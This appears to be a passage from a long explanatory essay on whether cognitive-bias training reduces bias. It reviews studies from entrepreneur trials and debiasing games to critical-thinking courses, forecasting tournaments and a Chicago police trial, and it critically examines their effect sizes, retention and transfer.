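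Descartes gave a fuller argument in his *Meditations* (1641). He claimed that he could clearly understand what a mind is and what a body is, each without thinking of the other. He argued that God could create separately any two things that can be understood this way, so mind and body must be distinct. This argument avoids the simple mistake, but only by adding premises about God and about how far a clear understanding can be trusted. Some philosophers still defend dualism with related arguments that don't mention God, while many others reject them, so we can't simply say that Descartes was wrong.

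Descartes's case shows that a secure starting point guarantees little. Few premises are safer than "I exist", but philosophers dispute what he inferred a step or two later. He could not test his conclusion by building something. Although he is the philosopher best known for rejecting received opinion, he relied on readers to find his mistakes. Before he published the *Meditations*, he had the manuscript sent to Arnauld and other critics, and he printed their objections with his replies.

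### Trials with entrepreneurs

Single cases can't show whether teaching people to reason this way helps them. Some randomised trials with new businesses give better evidence. Camuffo, Cordova and Gambardella, in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), studied 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders got ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether their idea was feasible. The researchers also taught half of the founders to state a theory of why their idea should work, draw hypotheses from it and test them rigorously, while the control group followed its own intuitions.

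For example, a founder who wants to sell second-hand prams online might write down her assumptions that parents will trust a used pram and that delivery will cost less than they save. Before buying any stock, she would decide what result would prove her wrong and then ask some parents.

The start-ups that learned this approach performed better than the others and were more likely to *pivot*, or switch to a substantially different idea.

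*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) extended the research to 759 firms in four trials, including the original 116. The trained founders were more likely to abandon their idea and tended to pivot a few times, rather than never or repeatedly. An earlier working paper with the same title, on the same 759 firms, had reported better results and fewer pivots overall.

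The first study found more pivots, the working paper fewer, and the published version a moderate number, so the effect on pivoting seems to depend a good deal on the sample and the analysis. The evidence that the training helps businesses looks more consistent. SDA Bocconi, a business school where several of the researchers work, emphasises that estimates were similar across the trials. The effect on abandoned ideas is harder to judge. Giving up a bad idea early saves money, but nobody knows how the abandoned businesses would have done.

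These trials are only an indirect test of first-principles reasoning. The training combined stating a theory with testing it, so the benefit may have come entirely from the testing. Nobody told the founders where to get their theories, so a founder could have based hers on a similar company that succeeded. The control group wasn't told to reason by analogy. The researchers measured only what happened to the founders' businesses, which also depends on luck and money, and not how often the founders' conclusions were correct.

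A direct test would give the same problems to two groups with similar knowledge, and have one group derive its answers from first principles while the other looked for comparable past cases. The result would probably depend on the problem. The group using past cases should be much more accurate in estimating the cost of an ordinary tram line. The group that added up the cost of materials might do better on a product that nobody has yet tried to make cheaply, provided that it knew enough about manufacturing to judge how much of the total cost comes from materials, which is a much larger share for a battery than for a computer chip.

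## Whether bias training reduces bias

The Italian founders learned a procedure for testing their ideas. Most people who hear about cognitive biases learn only their names and definitions, and it isn't obvious how this could change what they do.

### What has to happen for training to work

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, illustrates the difference with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Checking the first answer is easy, but most people don't do it, even at the best universities.

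Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) argue in *A User's Guide to Debiasing* that to correct their own biases, people must know a better rule, recognise when it applies, and be motivated to use it. Almost everyone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong knows how to add and subtract, but makes the mistake because nothing prompts them to stop and check.

With other biases, people may not know the rule. Soll and colleagues imagine a relative who wants you to invest in an internet business that a brilliant dropout started in a garage. It sounds promising because it resembles some famous companies, but you have never heard of the similar businesses that failed. Bayes's rule, a result in probability theory, combines the two considerations:

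odds of success = odds for businesses of this kind × (how common such a story is among successes ÷ how common it is among failures)

Suppose one such business in ten succeeds, so the odds of success are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a story this good is three times as common among the successes as among the failures. Given the story, the odds rise to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. That is more than double the original 10%, but the business will still probably fail.

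A chart entry that warns people not to ignore failure rates doesn't give them this rule, and they won't think of the entry just because a relative asks for money. Spellman calls lists of fallacies "not very useful", because researchers will keep finding more of them and fixing one error may produce another. She thinks it is better to understand how the errors arise. For example, people say they are happier with their lives when the weather is good, but the effect disappears if the interviewer asks about the weather first, so a reminder at the right moment is enough in this case.

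Motivation does not replace knowing which rule to use. Soll and colleagues report that paying people to decide well does little about biases that don't come from laziness, and can lead people to put more effort into the wrong method. *Reducing the causal illusion* describes an experiment on the tendency to credit a useless treatment when patients would have recovered anyway. Paying participants for correct judgements had no conclusive effect, perhaps because they thought they were already judging correctly.

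### Why knowing about a bias may not be enough

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) compared biases to optical illusions. They suggested that even if a wrong intuition remains compelling, awareness may help people recognise when not to trust it, just as someone who knows that two lines only look unequal can measure them with a ruler.

For predictions, they proposed a procedure that does the job of the ruler. An editor reads a new novel and thinks that only one in twenty recent books of its type impressed him more. He will probably predict sales in the top 5%. But sales are hard to predict, so his best estimate lies between that figure and the average, and the worse his impressions have been at predicting sales, the closer it should be to the average. Suppose the average novel sells 10,000 copies, one at the edge of the top 5% sells 50,000, and the correlation between his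 impressions and sales is 0.2. A rough estimate is then:

10,000 + 0.2 × (50,000 − 10,000) = 18,000

The editor can still feel that the book will be a best-seller, as long as he remembers to do the calculation. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had tested their procedure systematically.

Kahneman later wrote, in a passage quoted by The Skeptic's Dictionary, that, apart from some effects of age, his intuitions were as prone to overconfidence as before he studied the subject. He had improved only at recognising situations in which errors were likely. In a 2018 interview quoted by PsyPost, he doubted that even this skill would help most people. Training might prompt them to reason, he said, but "the world doesn't provide cues", and in a heated argument they forget the rules.

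In *Knowing is Half the Battle*, Santos and Gendler (2014) call the belief in their title the "G.I. Joe fallacy", after a children's cartoon that used the phrase as its closing line. They observe that people know $19.99 is practically $20 and still feel they are getting a better deal. An employer may know that a Black applicant is as likely to be qualified as a white one, but the weaknesses in the Black applicant's résumé will still stand out more. In their view, behaviour depends much more on habits, managing one's emotions and choosing one's situations than on knowledge.

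This short essay reports no experiment, and its price example is about how a price feels. A shopper who rounds $19.99 up to $20 before deciding has used her knowledge, however the price feels to her. The employer is in a worse position because he can't tell which weaknesses he would have overlooked in someone else. Having a colleague remove the names would help him more.

### Early attempts

Fischhoff's *Debiasing* (1982) reviews attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have seen it coming. Such attempts serve both to train people and to test how robust the biases are. *Debiasing* compares them to engineers loading a design until it breaks to learn where they can trust it. A bias that persists despite every attempt to remove it is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment.

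Most attempts to remove the biases had failed. *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?* (Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman, 2009) summarises the review as finding that warning people about a bias, telling them its direction, or giving them a little feedback achieved very little. Even long training with coaching and personal feedback produced only moderate improvements. A chart of biases contains only warnings and, at best, descriptions of each bias's direction, so this evidence suggests that it would do almost nothing.

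Telling people to do something specific worked better. Milkman and colleagues report that people who "consider the opposite" of what they are about to decide show less overconfidence and hindsight bias and are less influenced by irrelevant numbers, although the instruction doesn't name any bias.

The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues were more hopeful about training. They studied whether people could learn general rules from statistics and economics and use them in everyday life. One such rule, the law of large numbers, implies that large samples are more reliable than small ones, so a diner who understands it might not recommend a restaurant after a single good meal. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, social science students improved more at such reasoning between their first and last years of college than humanities or natural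 science students did. Soll and colleagues add that economics professors are more likely than biology or humanities professors to ignore sunk costs in their own lives.

People choose what to study, so economics may attract those who already know when to cut their losses. But in laboratory experiments, people learned statistical rules for getting the right answer, rather than the names of errors. They also applied these rules to topics outside their training, although this effect faded over some weeks.

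### A game against a video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session could reduce bias. An American agency that funds intelligence research paid for the work and chose six biases that affect analysts.

The first experiment covered the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people), confirmation bias, and the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character when their circumstances are responsible). The second covered anchoring (staying too close to the first number considered), projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does), and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks).

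The participants were adults in Pittsburgh, most with some college education. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch a half-hour video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video defined the biases, showed actors committing them and suggested ways to avoid them. In the first experiment's game, players searched for a missing neighbour and cleared her of a crime. They had to judge people and test theories with little evidence. After each level, the game explained the biases, showed players how biased their choices had been and gave them practice questions.

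In the first experiment, 243 people took a test before training and another straight afterwards, and 238 did so in the second. About 80% of them took a third test online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. In the first experiment, the game reduced bias scores by 46% immediately and 35% at the follow-up, and the video reduced them by 19% and then 20%. In the second, the game reduced them by 32% and then 24%, and the video by 26% and then 19%. The table gives the effect sizes.

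| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, follow-up | Video, straight after | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

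These very large numbers compare people with their own earlier scores, not with an untrained group. Judging from the test statistics they report, Morewedge and colleagues appear to have divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and training lowers them by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Dividing by the standard deviation of the changes gives an effect size of 5 ÷ 5 = 1. The usual method divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25.

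The lack of an untrained group also means that some of the improvement may have come from taking the test again, or from realising which answers the researchers wanted. A result from the first experiment strengthens this concern. It tested confirmation bias with six kinds of question, only three of which the game taught. Straight after the game, players had improved almost equally on both sets (0.78 and 0.79). Two months later, the effect was 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the others. Morewedge and colleagues take the improvement on untaught questions as a sign that the training generalised. Perhaps it did, but it is odd that the improvement lasted better on those questions than on the ones the game taught.

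The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because both groups took the same tests. In the first experiment, the game reduced all three biases more than the video did, both immediately and two months later. In the second, the game had a clear advantage at first but only a marginal one after three months, and the two reduced anchoring equally.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that feedback and practice made the difference. That is plausible, but the game also took twice as long and taught rules of logic and statistics. Half of the players in the first experiment played only one of the three levels, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the rest. The extra practice therefore doesn't seem to have added much.

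The researchers also tested whether people could recognise and name the biases. In the first experiment, video viewers rose from 35 to 69 points out of 100 on this test and game players from 36 to 59, although the game had reduced bias more. By the follow-up, the video viewers had dropped to 51, losing more than half of their gain, but their bias scores were about as low as right after the video. A teacher who compared the two lessons only by a quiz on definitions could therefore choose the less effective one.

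### What the randomised trials found

Most of the trials that Swaryandini and colleagues reviewed compared trained students with a control group, so they are better suited to measuring how well training works. The 54 randomised trials had 10,941 participants. Across 160 results from 41 of the trials, the average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, that interval means 56 to 65 of every 100 trained students would score above the untrained average, compared with 50 if training had no effect.

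The interval accounts only for chance, and Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias. Here, bias means a flaw in a trial that could distort its result. For example, if students who learn nothing from a course drop out before the final test, the course will look more effective than it was.

The review also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when researchers are less likely to publish trials that find no effect. If ten unpublished trials had found an average effect of zero, and each trial counted equally, the average for all 51 would fall from 0.26 to 0.21. The true effect is therefore probably below 0.26, though probably not zero.

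Training reduced overconfidence well, but confirmation bias and representativeness were much harder to change. Swaryandini's explanation for the success with overconfidence, in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), is that people go on believing a home repair will take only a weekend because nobody corrects them, and that with proper feedback they could learn to judge better. For example, a student who feels 90% sure of each of ten answers, then finds that she got six right, learns that she was overconfident and by how much.

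Practice with quick feedback worked better than explanation. Michael Noetel, one of the reviewers, told EducationHQ that the university lecture was "almost the worst-case scenario", because students sit through it without making judgements. Video games did best because players make judgements constantly. He didn't think a game was essential, and suggested having students make predictions about their own lives and check how many came true. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* reports that the team also found it better to teach several biases together than one at a time.

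The advice about which methods to use is less well supported than the average effect. When a review compares trials of games with trials of lectures, the trials may also differ in their students and tests. The review's abstract says that more research is needed to find out which methods work best, which is more cautious than what its authors told journalists. Still, Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to their game or video, and their results mostly point the same way.

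### Teachers, students and schoolchildren

In *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention*, Stoycheff, Baruh and Cemalcılar (2026) tested a much shorter intervention on 1,038 teachers and students in more than one country. Everyone watched a video of a situation likely to produce one of 21 biases. The trained group then saw an extra segment that put the situation in a different light. They made fewer biased decisions than the control group, with an effect of 0.51 for teachers and only 0.11 for students. Students benefited only if they had subtitles in their own language, so some of the others may not have followed the video well enough.

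It is unclear how much of this counts as reducing bias. A teacher who thinks a student is lazy for falling asleep in class will judge him differently once she learns that he works nights, but she may be just as quick to judge the next student. Soll and colleagues don't count giving people new facts as debiasing, because people may already have been doing their best with what they knew. But the teachers who saw the extra segment, unlike the learners, were also less biased on later, unrelated tasks, where facts about the earlier case couldn't have helped them.

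The other new study supports Musk's idea of starting young. In *Overcoming cognitive biases to develop students' critical thinking skills*, Mayenson Bremnes, Betrancourt and Sander (2026) taught 92 fifth-grade pupils for 12 weeks about confirmation bias, arguments from authority and mistaking correlation for causation. The pupils improved significantly on 14 of 16 tests. If the lessons had no effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about one test would show a significant improvement by luck, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

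Some of the pupils' improvement might not be due to the lessons, because children of that age learn a good deal in 12 weeks of ordinary school and get better at a kind of test by taking it. The results also don't show that the improvement was large.

The lessons on authority included how to check a source. Afterwards, the pupils were better at identifying trustworthy sources and more often chose several instead of relying on one. They had learned to use authorities more carefully rather than to do without them.

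### Whether confirmation bias can change

*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* calls confirmation bias "almost impossible to budge" through education, yet the fifth-grade pupils improved on it in two kinds of test, and the Pittsburgh game reduced it by 1.09 immediately and 0.58 two months later. These findings conflict partly because researchers calculated the effects differently. The Pittsburgh figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so they would probably be much smaller on the scale used in the review.

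But this can't explain all of it, because the game also reduced confirmation bias more than the video did. The reported test statistics convert to an advantage of about 0.8 straight after training and 0.3 two months later. These figures are also somewhat high, because they adjust for people's scores before training, which reduces the remaining differences between people. Retaking the tests can't explain the advantage, since the video viewers took them just as often.

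The samples may also matter. The Pittsburgh participants were paid volunteers who each played the game alone in a private cubicle, while the review covered training for students, much of it presumably less intensive. The average effect of many courses can be close to zero even if one unusually good course works.

The most important difference is probably what the tests measured. "Confirmation bias" covers several habits. In one task that Morewedge and colleagues adapted, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel always has an even number on the back. Many people choose A and 4 when they need to turn over A and 7. The 4 can't disprove the rule, whatever is on its back.

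In another task, people choose questions to find out whether a stranger is outgoing. They tend to pick ones like "What would you do to liven up a party?", which make almost anyone sound outgoing. Nobody has a personal stake in the answer to either task. A course could teach someone to do both perfectly without changing his habit of reading only newspapers that share his politics.

The results for representativeness conflict in the same way. The review found it among the hard biases to overcome, yet people in Pittsburgh improved more on it than on any other bias. The test there included questions with a definite answer in probability theory. For example, a man is never more likely to be a librarian with glasses than to be a librarian, however closely he fits the stereotype, because every librarian with glasses is also a librarian. The game taught this rule, and both the game and the video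 told people to consider how common things are. Training that teaches the rule needed for a test should improve scores on that test, but it may help much less when someone is judging a job applicant.

Training can also change how people gather evidence. In a study of adolescents described in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, researchers persuaded volunteers that a bogus product had improved their physical and mental abilities. They then revealed the trick and taught them how to test whether one thing causes another. To find out whether a medicine works, one has to calculate:

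effect = share who recover with the medicine − share who recover without it

If 16 of 20 treated patients recover and so do 4 of 5 untreated ones, the recovery rate is 80% in both groups and the medicine does nothing. Someone who gives it to almost everybody sees many recoveries but has few untreated patients to compare them with. In a later task with an imaginary drug that did nothing, the trained volunteers were less likely than untrained adolescents to think it worked. They also gave it to fewer patients, so they saw more cases without treatment.

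The volunteers looked for evidence that could have proved them wrong, which is close to what a teacher would want from a lesson on confirmation bias. But the training and the test were very similar. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports that high school students who had similar training were still less prone to the illusion six months later, on a task with a different set-up and content.

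## Whether the training lasts and carries over to real decisions

The study that found students still resisted the causal illusion after six months is an exception, because researchers usually test people straight after the training, on the same sort of task. Such tests don't measure how much of the effect remains after a delay (*retention*) or whether people apply what they learned to different tasks or settings (*transfer*). A pupil who learns about sunk costs from the story of a failing factory shows retention if she can still answer a question about factories a year later, and transfer if she also walks out of a dull film without worrying about what she paid for the ticket.

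### The evidence up to 2021

In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for studies of whether bias training lasts or carries over to other situations. They screened 52 articles and found only 12 adequate. All 12 measured retention after at least two weeks, but only one also tested transfer. The standard for transfer was strict, requiring people to decide better in a realistic situation unlike the training, without knowing that anyone was measuring their bias. The review excluded six articles in which people had only answered more questions similar to those in the training.

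Eleven of the 12 articles were about games or videos, mostly aimed at the same six biases as the Pittsburgh experiments. The games usually still reduced bias 8 to 12 weeks later, generally more than the videos did.

In the remaining article, Aczel and colleagues compared two kinds of lesson. One taught definitions of the biases and ways to avoid them. The other taught people to recognise the same bias in different situations by analogy. Four weeks later, only the lesson with analogies had a measurable effect, and only on a combined score for four statistical biases. In the analogy group, 58% said they remembered deciding something differently because of what they had learned about these four biases, compared with 32% in the definitions group.

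Taking a test can also reduce bias. In an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, people who watched a video unrelated to biases were less biased eight weeks later than they had been straight after it. The games reduced bias by more than this.

Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that training substantially improves real decisions. They also argued that little should be expected from it, because many biases come from the way networks of nerve cells work. Information that enters such a network changes it, so people can't erase from their minds an irrelevant number they have just heard, just as they can't obey an instruction not to think of a pink elephant.

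That may be true of anchoring, but some other biases look more like following a bad rule. A man who keeps repairing a hopeless car because he has already spent so much on it thinks the money is a reason to carry on, and he could learn that it isn't. Korteling and colleagues also excluded research that wasn't explicitly about cognitive biases, including some of Nisbett's work on statistical reasoning, so their 12 articles understate how much researchers knew.

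### A semester of practice

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, concentrated on biases that come from using a bad rule. They studied 397 students at an American state university. Of these, 113 took a critical thinking course and the other 284 took introductory philosophy courses that didn't cover the same material. The critical thinking course taught five rules:

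- **Causal rule:** don't conclude that one thing caused another merely because they occurred together.
- **Regression rule:** after an unusually good or bad result, expect a more ordinary one.
- **Sunk cost rule:** ignore costs you can't recover when deciding what to do next.
- **Opportunity cost rule:** compare an option with the best alternative before accepting or rejecting it.
- **Gambler's fallacy rule:** don't expect coin tosses and other independent events to make up for an unusual run.

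The teacher introduced each rule in a *commitment phase*, with a case so easy that the students could usually state the rule themselves. In one case, someone who may choose any of three envelopes finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the other two. The students agreed that this was a mistake. After committing to each rule, they learned a phrase to remember it by, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses".

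A *recognition phase* filled the rest of the semester. Students worked on harder cases, with the rules mixed together so they had to work out which one applied. They needed this practice because someone who sees at once that an exercise programme needs a comparison group may still judge the death penalty by his politics. When students missed a rule, the teacher reminded them that they had accepted it, often by asking whether the new case wasn't just like the envelopes. This gave them practice in applying what they knew to a new problem, which Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do with a familiar story.

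At the beginning and end of the semester, all the students rated how much reason some facts gave for a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In the sunk cost question, Sam has paid a $500 deposit on a beach house and can't get it back. He now realises he would much prefer a week in the mountains. The conclusion is that the deposit counts in favour of going to the beach, and the right answer is 1. Lower ratings are better on every question in the table.

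| Rule | Trained students, before → after | Other students, before → after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Regression | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Sunk cost | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Opportunity cost | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 0.18 |

These are huge effects. Bishop and colleagues list earlier attempts to reduce the same four biases, and none had an effect above 0.75. A classroom lesson on sunk costs had an effect of 0.36. The method of calculation doesn't exaggerate the new figures, since dividing the difference between the groups at the end of the semester by the ordinary standard deviation gives even larger effects for the first four rules, from 1.3 to 2.8. Students' answers on the gambler's fallacy hardly changed, probably because most got that question nearly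 right from the start.

Every argument in the table is bad, so a student who had learned to doubt everything would have scored well. Bishop and colleagues therefore added two good arguments. In the bad causal argument, Moldova passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3% in two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. The good version adds that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. By the end of the semester, the trained students rated the bad version 2.73 and the good one 3.97. The other students rated them 4.65 and 4.24, so they found the argument slightly less convincing once it had a comparison group. The trained students' ratings of the good arguments did not change significantly more than the other students' did.

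### Sixteen months later

Bishop and colleagues emailed all 397 students again 16 months after the course and asked new questions about the same rules. One question was whether the lives and money a country has already lost in a war are a reason to keep fighting. Only 94 students replied, including 28 who had taken the critical thinking course.

The reported effects for these students range from 0.83 to 1.06 on the four rules that had improved. But each figure comes from an analysis of all three tests together, so it partly reflects how well the students did at the end of the semester. To show what remained after 16 months, the final column of this table compares the groups' ratings on the last test alone.

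| Rule | Difference between the groups at the end of the semester (points) | Difference after 16 months (points) | Difference after 16 months (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1.94 | 1.59 | 0.97 |
| Regression | 2.82 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Sunk cost | 3.84 | 2.31 | 1.32 |
| Opportunity cost | 3.06 | 2.63 | 1.52 |

The advantage shrank on all four rules but was still large. The new questions may account for some of the shrinkage. Untrained students did better on the question about the war than they had on the one about the beach house, which suggests that the war question was easier.

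The trained students had also become a little harder to persuade in general. They rated a good argument, for adopting the best of three health plans, at 5.57, compared with 6.27 among the other students. This reluctance could explain part of the lasting effect, but only a small part of the 2.63-point difference on the bad argument about opportunity costs.

The students chose their own courses, so those who took critical thinking may have been keener to improve their reasoning. But they began the semester with much the same ratings as everyone else, and keenness alone is unlikely to move an average from 5.37 to 1.41. Losing three-quarters of the students before the last test is a more serious problem. The 28 who stayed had done about as well at the end of the semester as the whole trained group, so they weren't obviously its best students, but they may have been the ones who cared most about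 the course. Each test also had only one question per bias, and a single question can be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the bias.

The biggest limitation is that the tests always looked the same, with a "statement of facts", a "conclusion" and the same scale. They also came by email from the researchers, one of whom had taught the course. A former student who gets such an email has a strong hint that he should look for one of the five rules. Kahneman's doubt was about what people do without such a hint. Florida State University, where Bishop works, says that the course prompts students to avoid these biases in their personal and professional lives, but the researchers didn't measure anything students did in either.

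The results are good evidence that people can remember how to use a rule for more than a year. Bishop and colleagues did not preregister the study (publicly fix their plan in advance), but they had found much the same pattern in an earlier group of 395 students, whom they followed for 19 weeks.

### A test that nobody announced

The one study of transfer in Korteling's review, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), took place at HEC Paris, a business school. The researchers offered graduate students a free session with the detective game from the first Pittsburgh experiment, and students signed up for a date within a 20-day period. After the sessions had begun, a different teacher gave them a business case called Carter Racing in one of their ordinary classes. The syllabus didn't mention the case, and nobody connected it with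 the game. The researchers could then compare students who had already played the game with those who had not yet played.

In the case, each student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to enter a race. Entering looks profitable unless the engine fails, and withdrawing has a definite cost. The morning is very cold. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed. A second graph, on a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races it finished. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

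Some invented numbers show why students need both graphs. Suppose the engine has failed three times in cold weather and three times in warm weather. From the first graph, which shows only these failures, temperature doesn't seem to matter. But if the second graph shows 15 races without a failure, all in warm weather, then the engine has failed in three out of three cold races and only three out of 18 warm ones, so the team should not race in the cold. Students who want to race have a motive to stop after the first graph.

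Of the 108 students who did the case before playing the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who played first. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 24. This is an effect size of roughly 0.33, close to the average of 0.26 that Swaryandini and colleagues found in trials where most students presumably knew what the test was about.

The printed version of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* says that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but its own percentages imply 19%, which is also the figure in the abstract on the publishing society's website. This means that the share who raced was about a fifth lower among trained students. Korteling and colleagues misread it as meaning that only 19% of the students showed any transfer, which is partly why they dismissed the result as marginal.

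Sellier and colleagues didn't assign students to dates at random, and more careful students may have signed up for earlier sessions. To check for this, they looked only at the 50 students who played within a day of doing the case, who were presumably more alike. Half of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those who hadn't yet. Adjusting for grades and several other characteristics also made little difference, but these didn't include the degree programme, and each programme did the case in its own course.

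The study had too few students to show whether the effect was still there after six weeks. Among the 57 students who had played at least 43 days before the case, 63.2% chose to race. This isn't significantly different from the 56.8% among students who had played more recently, so the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded. But it isn't clearly different from the untrained students' 72.2% either.

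It is also unclear what the students had learned. Those who had played the game gave fewer reasons for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more reasons against it. They paid no more attention to temperature than the others, although temperature was the reason to withdraw. Perhaps the game just made them more cautious. Sellier and colleagues considered this and found that students' confidence in their decision didn't explain the result, but that doesn't rule it out, because a person can be confident that caution is right. Bishop and colleagues could separate good judgement from general doubt because they included good arguments. The equivalent here would be a second case in which the evidence favoured racing.

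Korteling and colleagues object that the game may have taught a "trick" for testing hypotheses without reducing confirmation bias more generally. Even if they are right, it is worth teaching people a trick that they use without a reminder on a problem that looks nothing like the training.

### National risk analysts

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a training session that included the same racing case. The session took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture on biases followed by Carter Racing as a group exercise. The trainees included 71 people who assess dangers such as floods, pandemics and terrorism for a European government that the researchers agreed not to name. They were more than half of all such analysts in the country. The researchers also trained 118 master's students in related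 subjects.

Everyone took a test of confirmation bias before the session and another straight afterwards. Some questions described cases like that of a baker who replaces the usual fat with margarine, the sugar with honey and the white flour with brown. The cake turns out well, and he thinks the honey was responsible. To test this, he should go back to sugar and keep the other two changes, but people tend to keep the honey. Other questions had the same structure but were about national risks.

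The analysts were less biased than the students to begin with, and both groups improved by about the same amount. The test statistic converts to an improvement of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Even after training, the analysts gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions, and the students to more than 45%.

The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, as it did for the people who watched Rhodes's irrelevant video. Heerma van Voss and colleagues reduced this problem by using different questions in the two tests and swapping the tests' order for half of the participants. They also registered their plan in advance. But participants took the second test within minutes of an exercise on the same bias, so the result can't show that the analysts will assess the next flood better.

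The results from before the training may be more informative. The analysts were less biased than the students even on questions outside their own field, which the researchers hadn't expected. This counts against the view that good judgement is specific to a subject, although careful thinkers may be more likely to become risk analysts. Nearly half of the analysts and a tenth of the students said they already knew about cognitive biases, but this knowledge had no significant effect on how biased they were.

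### Forecasts that events could prove wrong

The right answer in Carter Racing was written into the case, but between 2011 and 2015 American intelligence agencies sponsored forecasting tournaments in which real events determined the right answers. Each year, volunteers estimated the probability of up to 150 events, such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some of the volunteers to training that took less than an hour. The team included Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had found that political experts were poor forecasters.

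The training covered common biases, but it mostly taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, to average independent estimates and to revise a forecast when new evidence came in.

The tournaments measured accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a question with two possible answers, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right, it is:

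Brier score = (1 − *p*)² + (0 − (1 − *p*))² = 2(1 − *p*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2. Someone who thinks a missile test 80% likely scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores much worse than a forecast of 50%.

Chang and colleagues report that training improved forecasters' scores by 6 to 11%. If a forecaster always gave the right answer a probability of 55%, a 10% better score would raise this to about 57.5%. Forecasters' scores don't differ enormously, so even a gain of this size was about 0.5 standard deviations in the first two years and 0.3 in the last two.

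The advantage also lasted through each tournament, which ran for eight to eleven months. This is much better evidence of retention than a second questionnaire, because the forecasters kept facing new questions whose answers didn't exist yet.

In the final year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used. Those who mentioned similar past events, or reference classes, were more accurate, but there was no such benefit for the principles from a political science module. This fits the case for reference classes but doesn't prove that they caused the improvement, because the choice of principle wasn't random. It also counts against the claim that only knowledge of a subject improves judgement, although about two-thirds of the forecasters had some graduate education and all could look things up.

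The analysis included only people who forecast more than 30 questions in a year. If the training led some weaker forecasters to drop out, the training would look more effective than it was. The forecasters also knew they were in a contest. The website asked them for a probability and showed them their rank, which constantly reminded them to think carefully. Few people get such reminders before they decide to marry or buy a house.

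### Police officers on patrol

A trial with the Chicago police comes closest to the conditions Kahneman had in mind. In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) asked whether officers make bad decisions partly because the work is so demanding. An officer who has to interpret a situation quickly may settle on the first explanation that comes to mind. A man reaching into his jacket could be going for a weapon or his identity card.

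The researchers worked with the police department on a course called Situational Decision-Making. It taught officers to consider different interpretations of what they see, according to a summary of the trial by J-PAL (2025), a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. This technique resembles the instruction to "consider the opposite", and officers practised it for the situations they meet at work.

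Dube and colleagues randomly assigned 2,070 officers either to take the course or not. They report that in later assessments, the trained officers considered more of the evidence and thought of more explanations for what people were doing, though this could be because they knew what the assessors wanted. They also report that on duty, the course made officers 23% less likely to use force or make discretionary arrests, and that trained officers arrested 11% fewer Black civilians.

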